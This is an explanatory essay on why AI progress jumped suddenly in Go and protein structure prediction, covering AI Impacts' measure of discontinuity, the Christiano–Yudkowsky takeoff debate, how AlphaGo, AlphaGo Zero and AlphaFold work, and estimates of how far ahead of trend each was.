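# Why AI jumped suddenly in Go and protein structure prediction, and whether general AI would do the same

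## What counts as a sudden jump, and the four properties said to explain it

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Protein structure prediction means working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules it is made of. Computers made slow progress at both for years. Then AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures to within about the width of an atom. Both results were well ahead of what earlier trends suggested.

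Some writers treat these results as precedents for a broad jump, meaning a sudden gain in ability across most kinds of intellectual work. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he argued that if a narrow program could go from below professional level to far above it in about two years, there was less reason to expect general AI to arrive slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* lists AlphaGo and AlphaFold among Yudkowsky's favourite precedents, and chess programs, which improved gradually, among those of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother change. The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that Go and protein folding were special because each had a precise objective, an easy way to practise or check answers, a fixed public benchmark and a small field of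 researchers. Most paid work lacks some or all of these, so on this view AI will get better at it more gradually.

### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for clues about AI, has worked out the most explicit definition. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls an advance a "discontinuity" when it pushes some measure of progress substantially above an extrapolation of the past. The size of the jump is the number of years that the old trend would have needed to get there. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the arithmetic, which comes to this:

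jump in years = (gain since the last record ÷ past yearly rate) − years since the last record

Suppose the best program at some task scores 300 points on a test, and the record has been rising by 10 points a year. Two years later a new program scores 440. The 140-point gain equals 14 years of progress at the old rate but took only two, so this is a 12-year jump. If the past trend is exponential, the same reasoning applies to ratios. If the record has been doubling every five years, a program that quadruples it after one year makes ten years of progress, which is a nine-year jump.

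Because the measure subtracts elapsed time, a field that stands still for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once has a jump of zero. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of 100 years or more large. Those thresholds suit ships and bridges, which have centuries of records, but they are coarse for AI, where useful records may go back only a decade or two and a jump of eight years would still surprise people in the field.

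The formula's result depends partly on judgment, because someone has to choose the trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were following a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than any exponential. For this reason, the group calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from a well-established trend. When the earlier record is noisy or sparse, a surprising point at the end of it is weak evidence of a jump.

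Whether progress counts as a jump also depends on the metric. AI Impacts excludes metrics that go from zero to something, since dividing by a past rate of zero makes any first step infinitely large. It also excludes metrics that nobody is trying to improve. One rich person could sharply increase the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns in the world, for example, without any advance in technology. The group raises a similar doubt about AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned several board games by one method. Even if AlphaZero was a jump in a single system's ability to play many games, it is unclear how hard anyone had tried to achieve that before.

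The usual measure of playing strength in games is the Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. Only differences between ratings matter. Under the standard formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a win. A 200-point lead gives about 76%, and a 400-point lead about 91%. Because a 200-point lead gives the same expected score anywhere on the scale, a steady yearly gain in Elo is a natural trend to extrapolate.

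People can still disagree about which scale to use, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did in a 2021 discussion with Cotra. Christiano described past progress in Go in "stones", the unit Go players use for handicaps. Yudkowsky worried that someone had chosen this scale in hindsight because it made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano answered that a "stone" was only a name for a fixed difference in Elo (230 points, by DeepMind's conversion) and that the graph of past progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. That is the right sort of defence, because a graph made before AlphaGo could not have been fitted to its results. Christiano also pointed out that ratings based on a program's games against itself tend to exaggerate differences at the top of the scale, which can make a jump look bigger than it was.

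### Jumps, bends and steep slopes

A jump in level is a single advance that lands far above the trend. Progress may then return to its old pace or stop. The *Great Eastern*, for example, remained the largest ship in the world for some forty years.

A lasting change in the rate of progress differs from a sudden jump in that the trend line bends but has no gap. In land speed records, for example, AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years when measured against the whole run of records, yet the rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. Both patterns can occur together when a new technology starts far above the old trend and then keeps improving faster than the old one did.

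Progress can also be very fast but continuous. Astral Codex Ten, reviewing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerous to ski down. In Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. By the formula above, this need not involve any jump. A quantity that has been doubling every three months for a while is exactly on trend when it doubles again in the next three. People living through such progress might not care much whether it is continuous, but that does affect how much warning they get.

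Thresholds complicate this, because smooth progress on one measure can produce an abrupt change on another. In an earlier conversation with Christiano, also from 2021, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo contained little new technology compared with the AI that came before it, yet "broke trends on Go performance". He also observed that AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of determining protein structures, while the first AlphaFold was not. AI Impacts has a partial answer. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers, knowing this, would spend heavily to reach that speed, until the faster gun cost nearly a hundred times as much. There would be a jump in bullet speed but hardly any in value for money. The group admits that the argument is theoretical, and it works only if people can foresee the threshold.

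### The four properties

A precise objective is a rule that determines, beyond dispute, how good any result is. A hundred-metre race has one because runners are judged by their times. A wedding speech doesn't, because guests can disagree about whether it was good, and nobody could say how much better it was than the last one.

Easy simulation and easy verification both let an AI system make many attempts and find out quickly which were good. A simulator is a program that reproduces the task's environment. Solitaire is easy to simulate because a computer can play thousands of games exactly as they would go on a table. Cotra and Narayanan discuss a harder case, booking people's holidays, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* An AI travel agent has to deal with real conditions to make mistakes it can learn from, which takes time, and customers may not want it to make those mistakes on their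 holidays. Verification means checking an answer rather than finding one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, contrasts sudoku, where a finished grid takes moments to check, with a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test.

Protein folding fits this property less well than people tend to assume. Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, notes that finding a single structure by experiment can take years, so checking a prediction for a new protein was slow. But DeepMind had a public archive of about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined over decades. Wei makes the general point that work done in advance can make a hard check easy, as an answer key does for a maths exam, and the archive served as that key. Go didn't need one, because a computer can play any game to the end and count the score.

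A fixed public benchmark is a test that stays comparable over time and whose results everyone can see. The marathon is one, because the distance does not change and the times are public. There is no such benchmark for the quality of a city's restaurants, since menus, critics and tastes all shift. A benchmark can speed up progress by giving researchers something to compete over. It also makes progress visible, which biases the record of past jumps. AI Impacts counts an advance as a possible jump only if there are at least two earlier data points to compare it with, so known jumps will tend to come from domains with good records, whether or not a benchmark makes a jump more likely.

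A small field is a research area with few people and little money before the jump. One example is the record for the longest line of toppling dominoes, which a car company that cared about it could probably beat by a wide margin. Fuel economy is not a small field, because large car firms have competed over it for decades and have already made the easy improvements. Christiano relied on this property more than any other in the discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, saying that there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go" and that the first AlphaGo involved much more engineering effort than any earlier attempt. On this view, big jumps happen mostly in the early, "innovation" stage of a technology and become rarer as it grows into an industry.

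This property depends on where one draws the boundary of the field. Go programming was a tiny field in 2015, but AlphaGo took its main methods from machine learning, which was much larger. After any jump, a gradualist could define the field narrowly around the winning method and report that hardly anyone had been working on it. The property has some predictive value only if one defines the field beforehand.

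### What AI can learn, and what it learns suddenly

Several AI researchers have made lists similar to these four properties, though their aim was to identify problems that AI could solve. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, gave three criteria for such problems in his 2024 Nobel lecture: a massive space of possible combinations, a clear objective to optimise against, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator (ideally both). Hassabis puts the number of possible Go positions at 10^170 and the number of shapes a typical protein could take at around 10^300, far too many to try one by one. A program therefore has to learn which possibilities are plausible and search only among those, guided by the objective. Hassabis and Manyika (2026) went over the same criteria in an interview, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, where Hassabis added that "a lot of problems fit that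 description", which suggests that Go and proteins were not rare exceptions.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, proposed a "verifier's law" in 2025: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is; a check takes seconds; many checks can run at the same time; the result of a check closely tracks real quality; and a check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. In *Verifiability*, published the same year, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that the training environment has to be resettable (the system can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Where these conditions fail, a model has to rely on imitation or on whatever carries over from its other training.

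All three lists include, in different words, a precise objective and an efficient way to practise or check. None of them requires a small field or a public benchmark. Wei cites benchmarks as evidence for the law, because most of the popular ones test things that are easy to verify and AI has since solved most of them. Hassabis also lists a huge search space, which is not among the four properties but perhaps should be. Where brute-force search is hopeless, older programs may stall for years, which leaves more room for a jump when a program that learns arrives.

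These lists describe what AI can learn, but they don't explain why it would learn something suddenly. The rules of Go were as clear in 1990 as in 2016, and a computer could already play out a game and count the score. Properties that stayed constant for decades cannot by themselves explain why progress came in a burst at the end. Chess also has clear rules and is easy to simulate, yet AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. Wei expects AI to solve, within a few years, any solvable problem that meets the five conditions, and Karpathy expects rapid progress wherever tasks are verifiable, but either forecast could come true without a sudden jump.

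A jump requires a new method, a great deal of new money, or both. A precise objective and practice that takes few resources affect how much a new method can improve results, while the size of the field affects how many easy gains earlier researchers left. Anyone who argues from these properties against a broad jump has to show that they explain the sudden jumps in Go and protein structure prediction, and that general capability lacks them.

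Yudkowsky anticipated part of this reply in 2017. He granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, training in which a program learns from games against itself, but pointed out that people had still needed centuries to learn to play it well. Anyone who finds safety in the openness of the real world has to assume that the world is full of facts that even a very fast learner could not pick up quickly, although humans learn them from one another. He suggested writing that assumption down and watching for evidence against it.

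## Go: AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

### Computer Go before AlphaGo

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. Progress after that was slow. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs overtook human beginners before 1987 and the best humans in 2017, so crossing the human range took more than thirty years.

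Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu, for a beginner, down to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. One rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, which the weaker player puts on the board before play starts. Professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9, with much smaller steps. Handicap games are the main evidence of how strong the early programs were, and computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots the public games. At the end of 1997 Handtalk, then the leading program, won two of its three games against three trainee professionals from Taiwan, who each gave it eleven stones.

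The method that had worked in chess did not work well in Go. A chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, while the figures for Go are about 250 and 150. That makes around 10^360 possible move sequences in Go, against 10^123 in chess. No computer can search either game to the end, so chess programs look some way ahead and then score the resulting position with a formula. Nobody managed to write a good scoring formula for Go. According to computer-go.info, faster processors barely improved Go programs between about 2000 and 2006.

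From 2006, programmers got around this problem with Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays the game out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. It then runs more of these playouts on the moves that are doing well. Because the method scores only finished games, it needs no formula for judging unfinished positions. The work can also be spread over many processors. By 2012 the best programs had reached amateur 4 or 5 dan. Late in 2014 programmers also began to use neural networks, which learn from examples, to predict the moves a strong player would make.

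Professionals were still well ahead of Go programs in September 2015. That month Martin reported, in *Martin's Computer Go Adventures*, on an event where the programs Zen, Aya and CGI received handicaps of four, five and six stones against professionals. Aya won three of its four games, one of them presumably against the amateur in the field, and Zen and CGI won one each. The following month AlphaGo played a professional with no handicap.

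### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two trained neural networks to it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes these as a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which estimates who is winning.

The policy network takes in a board position and gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games that strong players had played on KGS, an online Go server. It picked the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier result. DeepMind then improved a copy of the network by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training procedure made the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less. The improved copy beat the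 original in more than 80% of games. With no lookahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which was running 100,000 simulations per move.

The value network takes in a position and predicts the result of the game. DeepMind first trained it on the human games. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning what a winning position looks like. Its error was 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each. The two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. No human archive was anywhere near that size, so even the first AlphaGo depended heavily on generating its own games.

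During a real game, AlphaGo combined the two networks in a search. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down a tree of possible continuations, at every step taking the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. A move with a high P gets a large bonus at first. After nine visits the bonus is a tenth of what it was, so whether the search keeps choosing the move depends mainly on Q.

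When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network estimates the outcome, and a much faster but cruder policy plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo averages the estimate with the result of that game and uses the average to update Q for every move on the path. When time runs out, it plays the move that the search has visited most. The policy network reduces how many moves the search considers, and the value network reduces how far ahead it has to look.

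Removing any part of AlphaGo made it weaker. On a single machine, the full program had an Elo rating of 2,890. Without the value network it fell to 2,416, without the fast playouts to 2,177, and without the policy network to 2,077. All three reduced versions still rated above Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs, which had a rating of 1,929. The policy network playing alone, with no search, rated only 1,517.

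The full single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 a larger version, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips (GPUs), beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games, but only 3–2 in faster informal ones. In March 2016 a version with bigger networks and a better-trained value network beat Lee Sedol 4–1. DeepMind later called this version AlphaGo Lee.

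### AlphaGo Zero's self-play loop

The first AlphaGo began by imitating people. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented a version that never saw a human game. AlphaGo Zero has one network, which takes in the board and gives out both a set of move probabilities, *p*, and a prediction of the winner, *v*. Training goes round a loop:

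1. The network starts with random settings, so its first games are nonsense.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of tree search, guided by the current network. The share of visits that each move receives becomes a second, usually better, set of move probabilities, π. The simulator enters here: the program has the complete rules, so it knows exactly which moves are legal and what the board will look like after each of them.
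3. When the game ends, the program counts the score and records the winner as *z*, which is +1 or −1. This is where the exact win rule enters. No other information about what counts as good play comes in from outside.
4. Training adjusts the network so that *p* moves towards π and *v* moves towards *z*.
5. At regular intervals the newest network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the job of generating games, and the loop continues from step 2.

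The quantity that step 4 tries to make small is

(*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third mildly penalises large values of the network's settings, θ, which discourages memorising.

The loop improves play because the network is stronger with search than without it. Training the network to imitate its own search makes it stronger, so the next search starts with a better network. Without the score at the end of each game to correct it, this process might drift toward a style that the network rated highly but that was actually weak.

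AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using one machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, by 89 games to 11.

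Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. The researchers also report that learning went smoothly throughout. The climb from random moves to superhuman play was therefore extremely steep, but continuous when viewed hour by hour.

Applying the rules of Go takes almost no computation, and the first AlphaGo's fast policy could play about a thousand games a second on one processor thread. Good practice games take far more, because every simulated position needs a pass through a large network. At 0.4 seconds a move and perhaps 200 moves a game, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games come to about twelve years of continuous play. To fit that into three days, DeepMind must have been running something like 1,500 games at once. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates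 that the computing needed to replicate the published experiments would cost around $35 million. That is much less than 4.9 million attempts at running a company would cost, but nobody in computer Go before DeepMind had that kind of money.

### How far ahead of schedule was it?

In their 2021 discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky came close to agreeing on a number. Christiano's first answer was that DeepMind had been five or six years ahead of the trend. After an objection from Yudkowsky he redid the sum in Elo. He put DeepMind's best system about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, and the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year. (Christiano called the system AlphaZero, but the ratings he was using are AlphaGo Zero's.) By the formula for a jump in the previous section:

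3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress; 16 − 5 years elapsed = a jump of 11 years

He then subtracted at least two years for the more powerful hardware used during play, and some more because self-play inflates ratings, which left seven to nine years. In a later note he settled on about ten, "all things considered", and conceded that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

The table uses DeepMind's published ratings for a rough check. It compares each version of AlphaGo with Crazy Stone and converts the lead into years at Christiano's rate, before subtracting the time that had passed.

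| Program | Date | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years at 200 Elo a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (beat Fan Hui) | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 6 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 1,810 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 2,929 | 15 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 3,256 | 16 |

Christiano's 3,200 is very close to the gap in the last row. But DeepMind's tournament used the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. If that was his baseline, only two years had passed, not five, and the jump before deductions is about 14 years. If he meant a 2012 program, it would have been a rank or two weaker than Crazy Stone and so a few hundred points lower, which gives 12 to 14 years. Either way, 11 years looks a little low as a starting point.

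The size of the jump depends more on the assumed past rate of progress than on the choice of baseline. At 250 points a year instead of 200, the lead over the 2015 program equals 11 years of progress, and at 150 it equals almost 20. Either rate is hard to rule out because nobody kept records for Go as good as those for chess.

It is also hard to say how much of the jump to subtract for hardware. Subtracting some makes good sense for the first AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues tested the 2016 program on different machines. Going from one GPU to eight raised its rating from 2,181 to 2,890, while going from eight to 280 added less than 300 points more. On one GPU it was only about 250 points above Crazy Stone, or little more than a year's progress, though it had less time per move in these tests than in the main tournament.

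The same deduction looks weaker for AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind (2017) charted the power rating of each version's chips, which fell from over 40,000 watts for the program that beat Fan Hui to a small fraction of that for AlphaGo Zero's four TPUs. AlphaGo Zero's network could also play without search, choosing the move it rated most probable. This took hardly any computing during the game, yet the network still reached an Elo rating of 3,055, more than 1,100 points above Crazy Stone.

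The computing had moved into training. OpenAI calculated in 2018 that AlphaGo Zero had taken 300,000 times as much computing to train as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Someone who had only watched the ratings of Go programs would have been just as surprised by the jump however DeepMind achieved it, but someone who had known how much computing DeepMind was about to use should have been less surprised. I know of no trend line from before 2016 that they could have used to estimate how much less.

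Self-play inflates ratings because each version learns mainly from playing closely related versions, and it may beat them more easily than it would beat an unrelated opponent of the same strength. To limit this, Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when computing the ratings, since AlphaGo's numbers would otherwise have been "unrealistically high". The ratings in the first two rows of the table are therefore more reliable than those in the last two, which rest mostly on games between versions of AlphaGo.

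An estimate of about ten years therefore seems reasonable, with several years of uncertainty on both sides. AI Impacts starts to call a jump moderate at ten years. The estimate combines a single jump with a period of faster progress. The program that beat Fan Hui was about six years above the old trend, and DeepMind's versions then gained another 2,000 points in two years, about five times the old rate. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) puts the rating of Ke Jie, the top human player, at about 3,700. AlphaGo was around that level when it beat Lee Sedol, and much of the ten years comes from gains after that match.

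Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's first estimate, which counted in handicap stones. He asked what the history of chess would look like if someone measured it in pawn handicaps, and said that going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan was "a HELL of a leap for 4 years". He was also astonished at the claim that AlphaGo Zero was eight stones better than AlphaGo. He said it would not have shocked him if even a perfect player could not give Lee Sedol nine stones and win. Christiano replied that his stones were only units of Elo.

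DeepMind's 2016 tournament suggests that Yudkowsky was right to distrust handicap stones as a unit. Four stones raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 Elo points, Zen's by 525 and Pachi's by 458, so a stone has no fixed value in Elo. This doesn't affect Christiano's final estimate, which uses Elo throughout. That estimate was closer to Yudkowsky's sense of the size of the leap than the earlier estimate in stones was.

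### The case that the first victory was less sudden than it looked

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, examined the Fan Hui result in early 2016, before the match with Lee Sedol. He thought it was impressive but argued that people should judge it against the resources used to achieve it. DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's rival project, darkforest, had one or two. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, far more than any earlier Go program on record. Comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone therefore meant comparing a large, well-funded project with a small one, and some of the gap would have appeared whenever somebody first spent that much.

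The smaller projects had also been improving faster. Darkforest's best version reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks better than a few months before. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly because its programmers had added neural networks. DeepMind's tournament included neither version, so it somewhat overstated AlphaGo's lead over its nearest competitor.

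Brundage also doubted that experts had been as surprised as the press suggested. The claim that AlphaGo came a decade early relied on predictions from a few people, such as Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, had told Brundage a year earlier that superhuman Go would take five years at most. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated from the trend at the time and predicted that computers would pass the best humans in four years, which was off by one year.

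Yamashita's forecast, the most striking item here, is weaker than it sounds. Progress slowed after 2011, as Brundage acknowledged, and anyone repeating the exercise in early 2015 would probably have named a later date. The forecast also conflicts with Christiano's trend of 200 points a year, at which a 2012 program would have needed until about 2022 to reach the level of the best humans. Yamashita must have been extending a steeper line, perhaps because progress had been unusually fast just after 2006. Two sensible people could extrapolate from the same history and get dates seven years apart for when programs would match human champions.

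AlphaGo Zero weakens Brundage's argument more. He had pointed out that AlphaGo relied on a large set of human games and that learning from self-play alone would be more impressive. Twenty months later, AlphaGo Zero did that, and it used far less hardware during play. His point about effort and money still stands, and if anything the cost of training strengthens it. But his conclusion that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead applies to the October 2015 program, and it agrees fairly well with the six years in the first row of the table.

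Other Go programs also show how far ahead DeepMind was. Some time after AlphaGo's victories, Uberdude's *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* reported that Zen had beaten a 6-dan professional with two stones, a first for a program on public sale. Uberdude set aside "DeepMind's helicopter airlift onto the summit of the Go AI mountain". By July 2017, according to the game list at computer-go.info, Zen and CGI had each beaten a 9-dan professional 2–0 on even terms. Other programs therefore reached a level like that of the first AlphaGo less than two years after DeepMind published its method, but by then DeepMind's own programs were much stronger.

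But Brundage also observed that hardware alone had carried AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, which suggested that human players occupy a fairly narrow part of the possible range of skill. If DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, with the same algorithms and better machines, the program might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single step. On this reasoning, the longer people neglect a problem, the larger the jump can be when they start work on it.

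### How far the four properties held

Go had a precise objective, but only at the end of a game. The scoring rules that people use don't give a well-defined result if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero under the stricter Tromp–Taylor rules. Nobody had a reliable way to score a position halfway through a game, and the value network was useful because it provided one.

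A computer can simulate Go perfectly, so what a program learned in practice applied equally to real matches. That was not enough by itself, since two older programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, also learned by self-play and stopped at a weak amateur level. They lacked AlphaGo Zero's much larger network, its use of search inside the training loop, and its computing power.

The public benchmark for Go was of only fair quality. The rules and board stayed the same, programs met in tournaments, and anyone could look up a program's rank on KGS. But according to computer-go.info, its data combine results from laptops and clusters of hundreds of chips, and use several rating systems that differ considerably. AlphaGo's ratings come from DeepMind's internal tournaments. The benchmark was good enough to show that a jump had happened, but a better one would have narrowed the range of plausible estimates of its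 size.

Few people worked on Go programs until just before the jump, when a well-funded company took over from a handful of programmers. The size of the field changed more than any of its other properties in that period. Ideas from the wider field of machine learning also helped. When DeepMind replaced the type of network used in AlphaGo Lee with a residual network, a design from image recognition, the program gained over 600 Elo points, equal to three years of progress at the old rate.

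## Protein structure prediction: AlphaFold at the CASP contests

A protein's amino acid sequence determines the shape the protein folds into, and that shape strongly affects what it does in a cell. Biologists can read sequences cheaply from DNA, but experiments to find shapes are slow and sometimes fail, so researchers have tried for half a century to compute the shape from the sequence.

A protein's structure is much easier to predict if experimenters have already solved the structure of an evolutionary relative. A program can use the relative's structure as a template, because related proteins keep nearly the same shape long after their sequences have diverged. Proteins with no such template are the hard targets.

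In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but their methods did not work nearly as well in practice. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, suggest that some of these groups had "predicted" structures they already knew. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists set up a blind contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), to test these methods. It has run every two years since. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. Teams typically have three weeks to send in their predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Assessors then compare these with the experimental structures, without knowing which team sent which prediction.

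The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. To compute it, a program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one as closely as it can. It then takes the central carbon atom of each amino acid and measures how far the predicted position is from the real one, in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. If P1 is the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 Å of the right place, P2 the percentage within 2 Å, and so on, then

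GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

A model with 40% of its atoms within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å scores 70. Very roughly, according to Lupas and colleagues, a random guess would score 20, a model with the right overall fold 50, and a model that is accurate both overall and locally 70. Above 80 the details start to be correct, and above 95 the model is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

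Because each cutoff is double the one before, GDT_TS behaves a little like a logarithm. Suppose every atom in a model is 6 Å out of place. They fall within only the 8 Å cutoff, so the model scores 25. If the error halves to 3 Å the score is 50, at 1.5 Å it is 75, and at 0.75 Å it is 100. Real models have both large and small errors, but the example shows why a steady gain in points per contest is a reasonable trend to extrapolate, as a steady gain in Elo is for games. Unlike Elo, the trend has to stop at 100, which a model scores once every atom is within 1 Å of its correct place.

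### From random guesses to the first AlphaFold

Predictions for hard targets at the first CASP were essentially random. After the second, one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Scores improved until 2002, mostly because programs got better at finding distantly related proteins to use as templates, and then changed little for more than a decade.

An idea from evolution ended the standstill. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a compensating mutation in the other. A program can compare versions of the same protein from many species, find positions that change together, and infer that they are close in space. For years this worked badly, because positions can also change together for other reasons. From about 2010, new statistical methods considered all the pairs at once and were much better at identifying those that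 touch. A few years later researchers added neural networks, which could find contacts even for proteins with few known relatives.

DeepMind first entered in 2018, at CASP13, and won. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who also competed, analysed the result in a blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). Until shortly before the contest, most programs predicted only whether two amino acids were in contact. Jinbo Xu's group had begun to predict the distance between them, but used only the most likely distance for each pair. AlphaFold used the whole range of possible distances and their probabilities. It turned these probabilities into a smooth function, lowest where the predicted distances were most likely, and adjusted the chain step by step until it reached a low point.

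The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, still predicted contacts but had a much more sophisticated program for folding the chain. AlQuraishi thought Xu's distances and Zhang's folding program together might have rivalled AlphaFold. Nobody had combined them, because the two groups were competitors who worked largely in secret.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

For the 2020 contest, DeepMind replaced almost the whole design. AlphaFold 2 goes from sequence to structure in these steps:

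1. The program searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position in the chain. If there are solved structures of related proteins, it can take those as input too.
2. The table goes into the trunk of the network, which DeepMind named the Evoformer. This uses attention, a technique from language processing in which a network learns how much weight to give each part of its input. The Evoformer also keeps a second table, with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. It updates each table repeatedly using the other. Evidence that positions 10 and 80 mutate together changes the entry for that pair, and the pair entries then influence how the network reads the sequences. It also compares entries in threes, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C.
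3. A second part, the structure module, places the amino acids in space. It treats each one as a small rigid piece and shifts and rotates the pieces into a complete model.
4. The program feeds its output back in as new input and repeats the process. The review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives the number of these cycles as three.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where experimenters deposit their results. Training adjusted every part of the network to reduce the difference between the predicted structure and the experimental one. In the first AlphaFold, the network learned only to predict distances, and a separate procedure built the shape, so training could not use errors in the shape to correct the network. DeepMind also ran AlphaFold 2 on proteins of unknown structure and added its most confident predictions to the training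 data.

### How many contests' worth of progress?

AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 was 92.4. AlQuraishi (2020), *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, counted only five of its 93 predictions scoring below 70. The results were so good that one assessor said the team must either be close to solving the problem or have cheated. Lupas and colleagues, also assessors that year, had a way to check. For almost ten years they had been unable to turn their experimental data on one membrane protein into a structure, so there was no answer for any team to copy. They solved it readily with AlphaFold 2's model as a starting point.

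The table gives Lupas and colleagues' approximate scores for hard targets, alongside AlphaFold's results on all targets.

| Contest | Best scores on hard targets | AlphaFold on all targets |
|---|---|---|
| CASP1 (1994) | essentially random | did not enter |
| CASP12 (2016) | about 40 | did not enter |
| CASP13 (2018) | over 60 | best model for about a third of targets |
| CASP14 (2020) | usually over 80 | best model for 88 of 97 targets; median 92.4 |

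AlQuraishi described the first AlphaFold as "roughly two CASPs in one", or more exactly 1.8, compared with the average rate of progress from CASP10 to CASP12. That is 3.6 years of progress in two years, a jump of only 1.6 years. He pointed out that scores had risen by about as much between CASP11 and CASP12, when academic groups made the gains and hardly any newspapers covered them.

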